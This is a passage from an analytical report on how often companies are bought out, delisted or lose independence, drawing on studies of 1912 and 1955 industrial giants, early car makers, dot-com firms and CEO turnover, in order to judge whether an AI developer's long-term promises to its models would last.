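Mauboussin and Callahan report that buyouts were less than 2% of merger delistings from 1977 to 2000 and have been more than 20% since then. The first figure is hard to reconcile with other counts. Doidge and colleagues (2015) found that buyouts using large amounts of debt were 8.1% of acquisitions of listed companies from 1981 to 1996 and 6.8% from 1997 to 2012. Their 2025 update also counts acquisitions by private companies with no business of their own, a wider group that includes most buyout vehicles. This group's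 share of acquisitions peaked at over 30% in the 1980s, fell to its lowest in the mid-1990s, and has been over 20% in almost every year since 2003.

Buyouts are therefore much more common than in the 1990s, but the increase looks partly like a return to the level of the 1980s. White & Case's *Jumbo deals push US take-private activity to new heights* (2026) counts 39 private equity purchases of listed US companies in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE* (Ritter) gives 3,657 listed domestic operating companies at the end of 2025. That means private equity firms buy about 1.1% of listed companies a year, close to the 0.9% estimated by taking a fifth of the 4.6% merger rate. A company's chance of being bought out within ten years is about 6% to 8%, allowing for the chance that it disappears in another way first.

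The largest AI developers are probably less likely to be bought out, because they would cost so much. The total value of buyouts more than doubled in 2025, to $242.9 billion. The largest that White & Case describe is the $55 billion purchase of the games company Electronic Arts by two investment firms and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. White & Case call it possibly one of the largest debt-financed buyouts ever. A developer worth several hundred billion dollars would cost many times as much as Electronic Arts.

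### Changes of control that leave the shares trading

A shareholder with 40% of the votes can often choose a company's directors, because many small shareholders do not vote. If that shareholder sells the whole block to one buyer, control changes hands but the company stays listed under the same name. Records of many such sales exist, because US investors generally have to disclose stakes above 5%. But the delisting data have no code for these sales, so we can't use them to calculate a rate to compare with the 4.6% for mergers.

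In a spin-off, a company turns one of its businesses into a separate company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders. Mauboussin and Callahan found that spin-offs made up 11% of new listings from 1976 to 2022. Both companies have the same owners on the first day, but the new one has its own board and chief executive, and the owners increasingly differ as people trade the shares. General Electric announced in 2021 that it would split into three companies, for healthcare, energy and aerospace. If an AI developer did something similar, the old models' weights could end up in one company and the people who promised to keep them in another.

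Activist investors buy a stake, usually a small one, and press the board to change its strategy, replace directors or sell the company. FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, reported a record 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025. About half of the campaigns in the second half of the year included a demand related to mergers or acquisitions, according to Barclays research cited by White & Case. The total does not show how many boards agreed to the demands, and any sale that an activist forces is already counted in the merger figures.

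For an average listed company, a 33% chance of acquisition within ten years is closer to a minimum than a full estimate of the chance that control changes, because it excludes bankruptcies and block sales.

Super-voting shares can reduce the risk for a particular company. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the shares and each carries ten votes, while everyone else's carry one. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or 53% of the total. Without the founder's support, no buyer can take over the company and no activist can win a vote to replace the board. The founder may still agree to sell the company if the price is right. The shares also concentrate the risk in one person, because control can pass to others when the founder sells, retires or dies. Some companies' rules turn super-voting shares into ordinary ones at that point or after a fixed number of years. The delisting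 rates combine companies with and without super-voting shares, so they do not show how much protection the shares give.

### Do companies now die younger?

Reeves and Pueschel studied about 35,000 companies listed in the United States since 1950 and concluded that companies were "perishing sooner than ever". They counted mergers as deaths along with bankruptcies, so their figures measure loss of independence as well as failure. The average age at death had nearly halved in three decades. The chance of disappearing within five years had risen from 5% to 32%, in companies of every size and in every sector.

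The average age at which listed companies disappear is a poor measure of their risk of disappearing, because it also depends on how many companies are new. Suppose an exchange has 100 companies that listed thirty years ago and 100 that have just listed, and each has an 8% chance of disappearing in a year. In the first year eight from each group disappear, on average about fifteen years after listing. Without the new companies the average would have been thirty years, although the risk to each company is the same. The United States had large waves of new listings in the 1980s and 1990s, which would have lowered the average age even if no company had become more likely to disappear.

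The rise in five-year risk is better evidence, but its starting point is doubtful. Like Daepp and colleagues, Reeves and Pueschel used Compustat, whose early records mainly cover companies that lasted, and the 5% figure dates from that period. The yearly rates that Doidge and colleagues (2015) calculated from CRSP start only in 1975, but they avoid this problem. Averaging them gives the following:

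| Period | All delistings, per year | Mergers | For cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1980–1989 | 8.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 1990–1999 | 8.8% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2000–2009 | 9.4% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2012 | 7.6% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The risk rose, but by less than Reeves and Pueschel report. Their five-year risk of 32% is equivalent to 7.4% a year, about the rate in CRSP data for 2010 to 2012. But their five-year risk of 5% is equivalent to only 1% a year, far below the 5.0% a year of the late 1970s.

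Mauboussin and Callahan found that the share of newly listed companies that survived five and seven years fell from the 1970s to the 1990s and recovered in the 2000s and 2010s. Doidge and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern. Of the companies that listed from 1975 to 1996, 63% lasted five years, compared with 51% of those that listed from 1997 to 2000 and 65% of those that listed from 2001 to 2007. Mauboussin and Callahan think the recovery probably has more to do with which companies were listed than with the pace of innovation. Fewer small companies now go public, and those that do wait longer.

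The two accounts mostly agree about the years before 2000. They differ over whether the decline continued, and the later data support Mauboussin and Callahan. *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, still claims that company lives are getting shorter, and states that the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, now lasts under 20 years. But a company can drop out of an index by growing more slowly than others. For a promise made in 2026, a constant loss of about 8% of listed companies a year is a better starting assumption than a rising rate.

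Reeves and Pueschel also thought that Daepp and colleagues had missed the trend by pooling companies from different decades. The two findings are compatible, because the risk of disappearing in a given year can be the same for a company that listed five years ago as for one that listed fifty years ago, and still be higher for both in 2000 than in 1975.

BCG also found that the companies whose revenue was shrinking fastest were the most likely to disappear, but those growing fastest were almost as likely to, and companies with moderate growth were the least likely. The pattern held after Reeves and Pueschel allowed for age, size, industry and profitability. They do not separate fast growers that failed from those that were bought, so the result is a reason to doubt that a fast-growing AI developer will stay independent, but weaker evidence that it will collapse.

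## The largest companies of 1912 and 1955

The general rates at which listed companies disappear come mostly from small and medium-sized firms. The leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the largest companies of earlier decades may be a better comparison. Researchers have followed the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 and the largest American industrial companies of 1955. Companies in both groups disappeared much more slowly than listed companies in general, though the rate depends on what counts as disappearing.

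### The world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall compared companies to trees in a forest, where some grow taller than others but all eventually weaken with age. By 1910, after the rise of enormous corporations, he had revised his view and thought that companies like these often stagnated but did not easily die. In *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX*, the business historian Leslie Hannah (1996) tested the revised view by taking the 100 mining and manufacturing companies with the highest stock market value in 1912 and tracing each of them to 1995. The largest, US Steel, had 221,025 employees.

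In 1995, 52 of the 100 companies were clearly independent and 48 had disappeared. Only 21 were still among the world's 100 largest industrial companies. Hannah also compared each company's value in 1995, or when it disappeared, with its value in 1912, after adjusting for the general rise in share prices. The median company had kept 40% of its value. Liquidation, dissolution or bankruptcy affected 29 companies, though not all of them disappeared as a result. Texaco went bankrupt in 1987 but was still one of the great successes on the list, at about five times its 1912 size.

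Hannah started with the hundred largest companies of 1912 because people mostly remember the companies that did well. Procter & Gamble, Shell and Siemens are still familiar, but hardly anyone remembers Central Leather, Cudahy Packing or the German company Hohenlohe, which were also on the list. Hannah found that a company on the list was about three times as likely to decline as to grow. A historian who started with the largest companies of 1995 would find only companies that had grown or held their place, and might conclude that big companies are good at adapting.

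Even so, starting from 1912 makes the largest companies look somewhat safer than they were. By then they had been corporations for 32 years on average and had survived the shake-out that followed the merger boom around 1900. Hannah expects that a list from 1900 would show many more failures. AI developers have not yet been through a comparable shake-out.

His definition of survival is also unusual, because he looked for a company's economic successor, whatever had happened to its legal form, products or brands. American Tobacco counts as surviving in American Brands, although by 1995 American Brands had left the US tobacco business and sold the subsidiary that used the original name. Bayer counts as surviving although it spent years inside IG Farben, a chemical group that the Allies later broke up. But a company that belonged to another in 1995 counts as gone, even if it was still recognisable.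 National Biscuit and Imperial Tobacco both count as gone for this reason, although their owners were already preparing to make them independent again.

This definition of survival is sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict for judging whether a promise to a model would last. An AI developer that went bankrupt, changed owners and moved into insurance could count as a survivor, while one that became a careful buyer's subsidiary would not, even if it kept all its promises.

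Hannah's appendix gives the fate of each company, usually with a date. About 40 of the disappearances were acquisitions, six were nationalisations and three were liquidations or bankruptcies. These add up to 49 instead of 48 because a few cases are ambiguous. In *Size and Scale*, the economist John Kay also concludes from Hannah's data that great corporations rarely go bust, and usually end when a more successful company buys them after a long decline. J & P Coats, a British textile company, ranked third in the world in 1912. It had lost about 70% of its value relative to the stock market when it was taken over in 1986. Pullman, the American maker of railway cars, ranked fourth and had lost about 90% on the same measure by 1980.

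The dates suggest that the risk of disappearing rose. About 19 companies disappeared before 1960, an average of 0.4% a year. About 30 disappeared between 1960 and 1995, an average of 1.3% a year, all through acquisitions. The later rate is probably the better guide to the coming decades, because today's largest companies also operate in an active takeover market.

Hannah considers nationalisation the greatest risk to the 1912 giants, and one that grew with a company's size. At some point governments took over every Russian, Mexican and French company on the list, many of the German ones and parts of some British ones. The American delisting records contain nothing comparable. If a government decided that AI was too important to leave in private hands, the largest developers would be the most likely targets. Whether their promises were kept would then depend on officials who had not made them.

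### The Fortune list of 1955

In 1955 the magazine *Fortune* published its first ranking of the 500 largest American industrial companies by sales. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the 2018 ranking, which covers 1,000 companies from all industries. Only 388 of those were industrial, so the paper uses the 388 largest companies from 1955.

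By 2018, 21% of them were still on the list. Another 21% had become part of a company on the list, as Quaker Oats did when PepsiCo bought it. Foreign companies, which *Fortune* leaves out, had acquired another 22%. The remaining 36% include companies that failed, but may also include some that became too small for the list or were sold to smaller buyers.

A company that is acquired has not always survived in any useful sense. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor results, and US Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. Ma and colleagues therefore warn that counting acquired companies as survivors may overstate survival. This matters for promises because the buyer of a bankrupt company can often take the assets without taking on many of the obligations.

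A better-known figure from the same rankings makes large companies look much more fragile. Only 49 companies were on every list from 1955 to 2024 (Colvin, 2024, *Only 49 companies have been on the Fortune 500 for all 70*). That looks like a loss of 90% of the 500 companies on the 1955 list, or 3.4% a year.

But a company can leave the ranking without going out of business. Companies must qualify again every year, and one that misses the list for a single year is permanently excluded from the count of 49, even if it returns. Until the mid-1990s the list covered only industrial companies. *Fortune* then opened the same 500 places to retailers, banks, insurers and utilities, which pushed out some industrial companies that had not shrunk. The revenue needed for a place has also risen, to $7.5 billion in 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *What is a Fortune 500 company?*). A company also drops out if it moves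 its incorporation abroad, or if it goes private and stops filing accounts with a government agency.

The 21% that Ma and colleagues found equals 81 companies. At least 32 of them are missing from the 49, although they were still among the 1,000 largest in the country in 2018.

### Yearly risks for giants and for ordinary listed companies

Of Hannah's companies, 52% were left after 83 years, so the average hazard was −ln(0.52)/83, or 0.8% a year. The table gives the same calculation for the other counts, and the chances of lasting ten and thirty years if each hazard stayed constant.

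| Group and what counts as lasting | Share left | Hazard per year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 giants: independent | 52% after 83 years | 0.8% | 92% | 79% |
| 1912 giants: still in the top 100 | 21% after 83 years | 1.9% | 83% | 57% |
| 1955 giants: still on the list | 21% after 63 years | 2.5% | 78% | 48% |
| 1955 giants: on the list or owned by a company on it | 42% after 63 years | 1.4% | 87% | 66% |
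| 1955 giants: as above, or owned by a foreign company | 64% after 63 years | 0.7% | 93% | 81% |
| Listed companies in general | – | 5.8% | 56% | 18% |

The giants disappeared at between an eighth and a half of the usual rate for listed companies, which is 5% to 6% a year. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The 5.8% from Daepp and colleagues includes companies that only went private or stopped reporting sales, whereas Hannah kept companies on his list through bankruptcy, state ownership and even mergers that were later undone. But size probably also helps companies survive. Even after 1960, Hannah's giants disappeared at only 1.3% a year, while mergers alone removed 4.6% of US listed companies a year in later decades.

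The risk that a large company closes altogether is lower still. Ma and colleagues cite census data in which about 0.4% of American industrial firms with at least 500 employees exited each year from 2014 to 2018. At that rate, 89% would last thirty years. The rate is presumably this low because the data don't count a firm as having exited if a buyer keeps it running.

Kay disagrees about size. He writes that once a company is as large as the average listed one, growing larger has virtually no effect on its chances of long-term survival. His column gives no figures for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the gap in the table. He may be right about the largest companies, though. Hannah's companies grew on average to 1.4 times their 1912 value relative to the stock market, but to 1.2 times when the average is weighted by size, so the very largest did slightly worse than the rest. An AI developer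 worth a trillion dollars may be no safer than one worth a hundred billion.

If a leading AI developer lost its independence at the same rate as the 1912 giants did after 1960, 1.3% a year, it would have an 88% chance of still being independent after ten years and about a 67% chance after thirty. These figures are probably optimistic, because the 1912 giants were older than today's AI developers and mostly very profitable when Hannah's count began.

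### Generations that last while their members change

On each list of the largest American industrial companies, for 1917, 1955 and 2018, the founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920. The median age therefore rose from 30 to 57 to 98 years. Ma and colleagues call these companies a "special generation". They found a similar one in Germany but none in Britain.

Industrial companies founded between 1880 and 1920 remained prominent among the largest, but the leading companies within that generation changed. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 were from this generation, and only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. The other 87, including Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox, had been smaller or had grown slowly. No generation dominated among retailers and wholesalers. The median age of their largest companies rose only from 62 in 1956 to 75 in 2018, because younger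 companies kept replacing older ones. Only nine of the top 50 from the 1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018.

To explain this, the researchers built a mathematical model of an industry in which companies enter, have good or bad luck, and close if they become too unproductive. They then added a technology that allows production on a much larger scale. In the model, the cost of adopting it falls by 70% between 1860 and 1899, and only new companies can adopt it, because older ones are too rigid to reorganise. Every company also gets about 0.3% more productive with each year of experience, and competitors cannot copy what it has learned.

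With these assumptions, the model produces a generation of companies from around 1900 that is still the largest group in 2018, although luck keeps changing which of them rank highest. If the cost falls over a century instead of forty years, the new companies arrive too gradually to form a cluster. Without learning, later entrants catch up and the generation fades sooner.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. The first, fast market growth until 1970, would have made companies from the 1960s the largest group. The second, rising costs of starting a company, would have protected every existing company, including those from before 1880. Removing these older companies from the model required so much turnover that almost no company was on top in both 1955 and 2018.

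For AI developers to become such a generation, scale would have to be an advantage in AI, new companies would have to adopt AI more easily than old ones, and early developers would have to learn things that rivals could not copy. The first condition seems likely, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model over hundreds of millions of users. The second is doubtful, since Google was already very large when it became a leading AI developer. The third depends on how long rivals take to catch up. In a video from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Ma says that retailers can see how a successful competitor's shop works and copy it. If rivals can match a new AI model within months, AI may be more like retail than like oil refining. Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to know even whether the software and service companies of the 1970s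 and 1980s are a special generation.

Belonging to such a generation would not do much for a particular promise. Ma, Pugsley and Zimmermann (2024) sorted the companies of 1955 by founding decade in an earlier version of *Superstar Firms through the Generations*:

| Founded | Companies in 1955 | Still on the list in 2018 | On the list or owned by a company on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | 113 | 22% | 41% |
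| 1880–1919 | 209 | 24% | 44% |
| 1920–1949 | 61 | 10% | 41% |

Members of the special generation lasted hardly any better than older companies. The youngest giants were less than half as likely as the oldest to stay on the list in their own right, but just as likely to remain on it either independently or as part of a company that bought them. Only six of the 61 youngest stayed in their own right, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, an AI developer would also be a young giant, so the pattern is a reason to pay particular attention to whether a buyer would take over its promises.

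### Very old companies

Some companies have lasted far longer than any of these rates would suggest. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, lasted 1,428 years. At the 0.8% hazard of the 1912 giants, a company has roughly one chance in 80,000 of lasting that long. At 2% a year, the chance is less than one in a trillion. Kongo Gumi's long life therefore suggests that some companies face very low risks for centuries, but it does not help anyone recognise those companies in advance, because nobody has a list of the other builders working in sixth-century Japan.

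People who study only survivors tend to attribute survival to whatever the survivors have in common. Colvin's article on the 49 companies quotes the chief executives of Pfizer, Colgate-Palmolive and Eli Lilly, who attribute their companies' long lives to purpose and shared values. The companies that disappeared may have had just as much of both. Colvin discusses one of them, the meat company Swift, which ranked fifth in 1955. Swift expanded into life insurance, petroleum and underwear in the 1960s, and is now only a brand owned by the Brazilian company JBS. Textron, which also owned a collection of unrelated businesses, is one of the 49. Colvin explains the difference by saying that being a conglomerate was part of Textron's core but not of Swift's. If Swift had survived and Textron had not, the same explanation could have been given with the names reversed.

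Colvin's better evidence is a comparison that Jim Collins and Jerry Porras began in their 1994 book *Built to Last*, which matched companies they considered visionary with less successful ones in the same industries. Thirty years later, all 17 visionary companies eligible for the Fortune 500 were on it, but only six of the comparison companies were. This is a real test because Collins and Porras chose both groups before the thirty years began. But they chose the visionary companies partly for their past success, so the result may mean only that companies that were ahead in 1994 tended to stay ahead. Claims that a form of ownership, such as control by a foundation, makes companies last need the same kind of test, with the failures included.

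Many of the failures on Hannah's list had the advantages that people credit for long survival, such as valuable patents, famous brands, large scale and years of experience. Westinghouse Air Brake owned the railways' standard braking system, a position Hannah compares to Microsoft's. By the time American Standard bought it in 1968, it had lost about 90% of its 1912 value relative to the stock market.

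## Technology companies and the first firms of new industries

Hannah's giants had already outlasted many of their competitors by 1912. AI developers are at an earlier stage, so the early years of other industries may be a better guide to their chances. Many new industries go through a shakeout. At first, many companies enter with different products and different ways of making them. Once customers settle on a standard product, few new companies enter, most existing ones leave, and the industry usually ends up with a small number of companies. Mauboussin and Callahan report that researchers have found this pattern in dozens of industries.

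### American car makers

Mauboussin and Callahan illustrate the pattern with a chart of American car makers from 1885 to 1941, based on Wikipedia lists. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) uses a stricter source, a list of every make sold to the public from 1895, when commercial production began, to 1966.

| Year | Car makers |
|---|---|
| 1895–1900 | 69 companies enter |
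| 1907 | 82 enter, the most in any year |
| 1909 | 272 are making cars, the highest number ever |
| 1910 | More companies leave than enter |
| 1911–1922 | An average of 15 enter each year |
| 1941 | 9 are making cars |
| 1923–1966 | 15 enter in the whole period |

By the end of 1909, 490 companies had entered the car industry. Only 272 made cars that year, so about 220 had already gone when the number of companies peaked. The market kept growing strongly afterwards, so a lack of customers does not explain why the number later fell. The largest companies took most of that growth. Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911, and after 1930 those two and Chrysler made more than 80%.

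Klepper counts a company as leaving when it stops making cars, so a carriage maker that tried cars and went back to carriages counts as an exit. Only about 6% of the 725 companies that entered the industry left by merging with another car maker or selling to one. Among US listed companies in general, mergers account for 58% of exits. Most early car makers therefore left no successor in the industry that could have taken over their promises.

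The average entrant was a small workshop, so the leading car makers are a closer match for the leading AI developers. Klepper identifies 14 companies around Detroit that were among the industry's leaders between 1911 and 1920, and three prominent ones elsewhere. Only nine car makers remained in 1941, so at least eight of these 17 had disappeared. Counting from 1915, that is a hazard of at least 2.4% a year, nearly twice the 1.3% for Hannah's giants after 1960.

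Some of the surviving companies had also changed greatly. Klepper treats Chrysler as the continuation of Maxwell-Briscoe, which entered in 1904. Maxwell-Briscoe became the centrepiece of a large merger in 1910, which failed. Its successor, Maxwell, recovered, got into trouble again and merged with a competitor, Chalmers. Walter Chrysler, a former president of Buick, then reorganised the business under his own name. The statistics count all of this as a single surviving company, but a promise made in 1904 would have had to last through two mergers and a reorganisation.

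### Why early entrants lasted longer

Klepper's explanation of the shakeout doesn't depend on a standard product. It depends on research, by which he means everything a company does to improve its technology. In his model, a company's average cost per car is

cost = c − a·g(r) + ε.

Here c is a cost that all companies share, r is the company's spending on research, g(r) is the saving from that spending, a is the company's skill at research, and ε is bad luck, such as a sudden shortage of capital. The saving applies to every car, so a large company gains more from it. Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 to develop and saves $10 a car. A company that makes 50,000 cars gains $400,000, while one that makes 5,000 loses $50,000.

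Rapid growth is expensive, so companies that start early stay larger than equally skilled latecomers. As the industry's total output rises, prices fall towards costs. Eventually even a very skilled newcomer would start out too small to make a profit, so new companies stop entering. Existing companies keep leaving after that, and the newest and least skilled are the most likely to go.

In Klepper's model, competitors copy every improvement after one period, but the shakeout still happens because the largest company earns the most from an improvement before the others have it. The industry can end up with only a few companies. This matters for AI companies, whose rivals may be able to match a new model within months. In the model of Ma and colleagues, by contrast, easy copying helps later entrants catch up.

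To test the model, Klepper divided the car makers into those that entered in 1895–1904, in 1905–1909 and from 1910 on. For about seven years after entry, the three groups disappeared at similar rates. After that, the earliest entrants had the best survival rates and the latest had the worst. Theories that attribute a shakeout to one event, such as a major invention, predict instead that early entrants are safer when young but not when older.

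*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* traces the 1920s shakeout among American tyre makers to the invention in 1916 of the Banbury mixer, a machine for mixing rubber. It argues that companies leave because they fail to adopt new technology. Klepper and Kenneth Simons compared tyres with cars, televisions and penicillin. All four industries had long shakeouts, and early entrants generally came to dominate them, according to AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, a summary of their work. They also argued that some of the supposed standard designs appeared at the wrong time to have caused the shakeouts. A single invention may still have made the tyre shakeout worse, but it does not easily explain why early entrants did so well in all four industries.

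Early entrants had a large advantage over later ones, but few of them survived to 1941. Even if all nine car makers left that year had entered before 1905, they would have been 4% of the 219 companies that did.

The founders' experience also mattered. Nearly half of the entrants, 352, had no close connection with cars or a related business such as carriages, and they left the industry at a higher rate than the others. Another 145 were spinoffs, whose founders had worked for or started another car company. In their first years the spinoffs did little better than the inexperienced companies that entered at the same time, but later they did considerably better. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, would be a spinoff. It is five years old, so if AI followed the same timetable as cars, its early entry and its founders' experience would only now be starting to affect its chances of survival.

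### Internet companies of the late 1990s

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, found that almost half of the internet companies of the dot-com era lasted. After the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,185 in September 2002, many people concluded that nearly all of these companies had failed.

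Their sample came from 1,142 business proposals that one American venture capital fund received, mostly from companies it did not finance. A sample of famous or well-funded companies would have left out most of the industry. They kept the proposals for internet businesses and dropped 205 that never had a working website with something to sell. That left 788 companies, which they followed to 2004.

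A company counted as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service described in the proposal. A company counted as an exit if its website was still online but nobody had updated it for years. By this definition, 376 companies, or 48%, survived. Other companies had bought 57 of them, so about 40% of the companies in the sample had survived and were still independent. The survival rate falls to 38% if the 205 businesses that never opened count as failures.

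This definition is more relevant to a promise than most others in this field, because it depends on whether anyone still does what the company set out to do, whoever owns it. But storing an old model's weights, unlike continuing to sell a service, is not usually profitable.

About 53% of the internet companies lasted five years, close to the figure of about half for all new US workplaces. The exit rates that Goldfarb and colleagues collected for other new industries were similar or higher, except in penicillin:

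| Industry and period | Exits per year | Share left after 10 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1900–1909 | 15% | 20% |
| Cars, 1910–1919 | 18% | 14% |
| Tyres, 1905–1920 | 10% | 35% |
| Tyres, 1922–1931 | 19% | 12% |
| Televisions, 1950–1952 | 15% | 20% |
| Penicillin, 1943–1954 | 5.6% | 56% |
| Internet, 2000–2004 | 14% | 22% |

In 1921, the worst year for tyre makers, 30% of them left the industry. Exit rates this high do not last for decades, because the weakest companies leave first. But a company in a new industry can face two or three times the usual risk of exit for ten years or more, and ten years is the shorter of the two periods that matter for a promise made in 2026.

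Goldfarb and colleagues found no measurable relationship between how much money a company had received from investors and whether it survived, after allowing for when it started and how it planned to earn revenue. Of the 138 companies that had received at least $3 million, half were gone by 2004. One possible reason is that investors can close a company that earns a modest income but will never repay them, whereas a founder without investors might keep it going. Another is that well-funded companies spent the money on growing as fast as possible, which Goldfarb and colleagues think was the wrong strategy for most internet businesses. They suggest that the strategy also discouraged people from starting competing companies, which would have made survival easier for those already in the market.

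This result may not apply to the leading AI developers, which have raised far more than these companies. Even the companies with venture capital raised an average of $23.5 million. The result is still a reason not to treat a large investment as proof that a developer will last.

A collapse in share price is also a poor sign of whether a company will disappear. Amazon's shares lost more than 91% of their value between February 2000 and September 2001, but it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

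### Technology companies after listing

Internet companies that reached the stock market left it quickly. Wagner and Cockburn (2010), in *Patents and the survival of Internet-related IPOs*, followed 356 that listed on Nasdaq at the height of the boom. By March 2005, almost two thirds had left the exchange, a figure that includes acquisitions as well as failures. At the average delisting rate of 7.9% a year, only about 39% would have left in six years.

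These companies were unusually young and unprofitable. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) gives figures for technology companies in the year they listed:

| Year | Technology companies listed | Median age | Share profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 | 6.5 years | 91% |
| 1990 | 32 | 8.5 years | 94% |
| 1999 | 370 | 4 years | 14% |
| 2021 | 126 | 12 years | 22% |
| 2025 | 34 | 12 years | 24% |

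Technology companies now list at a much older age than they did in 1999, and they are usually much larger, but most still lose money. If Anthropic lists soon, it will be about as old as the companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 were at the time, but far larger.

Ritter's records of what happens after listing cover all industries together. Four years after listing, 76% of the companies that went public in the 1980s still traded on a major US exchange, compared with 68% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from 2000 to 2018, according to figures in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025). The low figure for the 1990s is partly due to acquisitions. Using the same records, Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, counted the companies that other firms bought, or that went private, within three years of listing:

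| Year of listing | Annual sales under $50 million | Annual sales over $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 1990–1998 | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| 1999–2000 | 20.9% | 14.1% |
| 2001–2011 | 13.0% | 10.9% |

The increase was mainly among small companies. Most of the technology companies that listed in 1999 were small, with median sales of only $12 million. Gao and colleagues argue that small companies increasingly gain from joining a larger one, because it can bring their products to market faster. The buyers were nearly always operating companies. Investment firms made only two of the 106 acquisitions of companies that listed in 1999.

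Successful technology companies often give up their independence before they go public. Investors in a successful venture-backed company usually get their money back by selling it to a larger company in the same industry (Huang, Ritter and Zhang, 2024, *Going Public with IPOs and SPAC Mergers*). An AI developer that sold itself to a competitor would at least have a successor able to store and run its models. But the competitor would have its own models and might see little reason to spend money on a former rival's.

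Super-voting shares, which let founders refuse a sale, have become more common. In 1999, 6% of technology companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with 36% from 2015 to 2017.

### Sector, youth and timing

Companies that list during a boom are more likely to disappear, whatever their industry. In a "hot" market, many companies go public, investors compete for the shares, and prices jump on the first day of trading. In 1999, 476 companies listed and their shares rose by an average of 57% on the first day. In 2001, a "cold" year, 80 listed and the average rise was 8%. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study by Wei Wang and Chris Yung, who found that 41% of companies that listed in hot markets had delisted within five years, compared with 30% of those from cold markets. Mergers accounted for 60% of the delistings in the hot group and 70% in the cold group, which gives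 the following outcomes:

| Five years after listing | Hot market | Cold market |
|---|---|---|
| Still listed | 59% | 70% |
| Acquired | 25% | 21% |
| Delisted for other reasons | 16% | 9% |

About two thirds of the difference comes from delistings other than mergers, and most of those delistings are probably for cause. Weaker companies seem able to go public during booms.

*Initial Public Offerings in Hot and Cold Markets* compares several booms and quiet periods between 1975 and 2000 and finds that listings in both come largely from the same few industries. That points to timing as the cause, rather than a larger share of technology companies in hot markets. The internet boom was less typical, since technology companies made up 74% of listings in 1999 and 2000 but only 30% in the following two years. For those years, the effect of the boom is hard to separate from the effect of the industry.

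Timing alone cannot explain why so many internet companies left the exchange. At the hot-market rate, about 47% would have left within six years, but almost two thirds did. Their youth and lack of profits probably explain much of the difference. Most of the extra closures among new workplaces in the information industry also came in the first five years.

The evidence that technology itself makes a company riskier is weak. Daepp and colleagues found little difference between sectors in how long listed companies last. Car and tyre makers left their new industries about as fast as internet companies left theirs, and penicillin makers, whose technology was among the most advanced of the 1940s, had the lowest exit rate of the group. None of these studies compares technology companies with others of the same age, profitability and listing date, so the sector could still have a small effect. But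 an AI developer's age, the state of its industry and the market in which it lists are better guides to its risk than the fact that it sells software.

At the average delisting rate, a company has a 66% chance of still being listed after five years. For a company that lists in a hot market, 59% is a better starting estimate. A very large developer's chances should be better than that.

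## Chief executives and founders

A large US company usually outlasts the chief executive who makes promises on its behalf. About 8% of US listed companies leave the stock market each year, while 10% to 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new chief executive each year from 2016 to 2025, according to PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026). Founders who still lead their company when it goes public tend to last longer, but most start-up founders lose the job before then.

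### How often large companies change their chief executive

PwC counted nearly 600 changes of chief executive in the S&P 500 over those ten years. The CEO turnover rate, the share of companies that change their chief executive in a year, therefore averaged just under 12%. Other counts for 2025 are similar. *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, found 59 appointments in the S&P 500, and *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, found 61. Both are about 12%. *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) counted 64 departures from 500 large companies that the data firm Equilar follows, or 12.8%.

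Some commentators see a sharp rise in chief executive turnover. Zillman (2026), in *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine*, reports that companies in the S&P 1500, which adds medium-sized and small companies to the S&P 500, named 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010. Zillman writes that investors have lost patience with companies that spend heavily on AI and have little to show for it, and that activist investors increasingly target chief executives personally. Zillman also reports that boards are now making changes they put off during the pandemic, which would make part of the rise temporary. The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) also reports that turnover accelerated among large companies.

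The rise was small among the largest companies, though. The S&P 500 had about six more appointments in 2025 than in 2024, and only the same number as in 2017 and 2020. Small companies contributed more to the record, with 70 appointments among the 600 smallest members of the S&P 1500. Even with 168 appointments, the turnover rate was only 11.2%.

Turnover in the S&P 500 then fell. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* recorded 30 departures in the first half of 2026, compared with 36 in the first half of 2025. If the second half of 2026 has as many departures as the second half of 2025, the turnover rate for 2026 will be about 11%.

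If 12% of chief executives leave each year, half are gone after about five and a half years, 28% (0.88^10) remain after ten, and 2% remain after thirty. At that rate, a company that makes a promise in 2026 can expect 1.2 changes of chief executive by 2036 and 3.6 by 2056, so three or four successors would probably have to keep a thirty-year promise.

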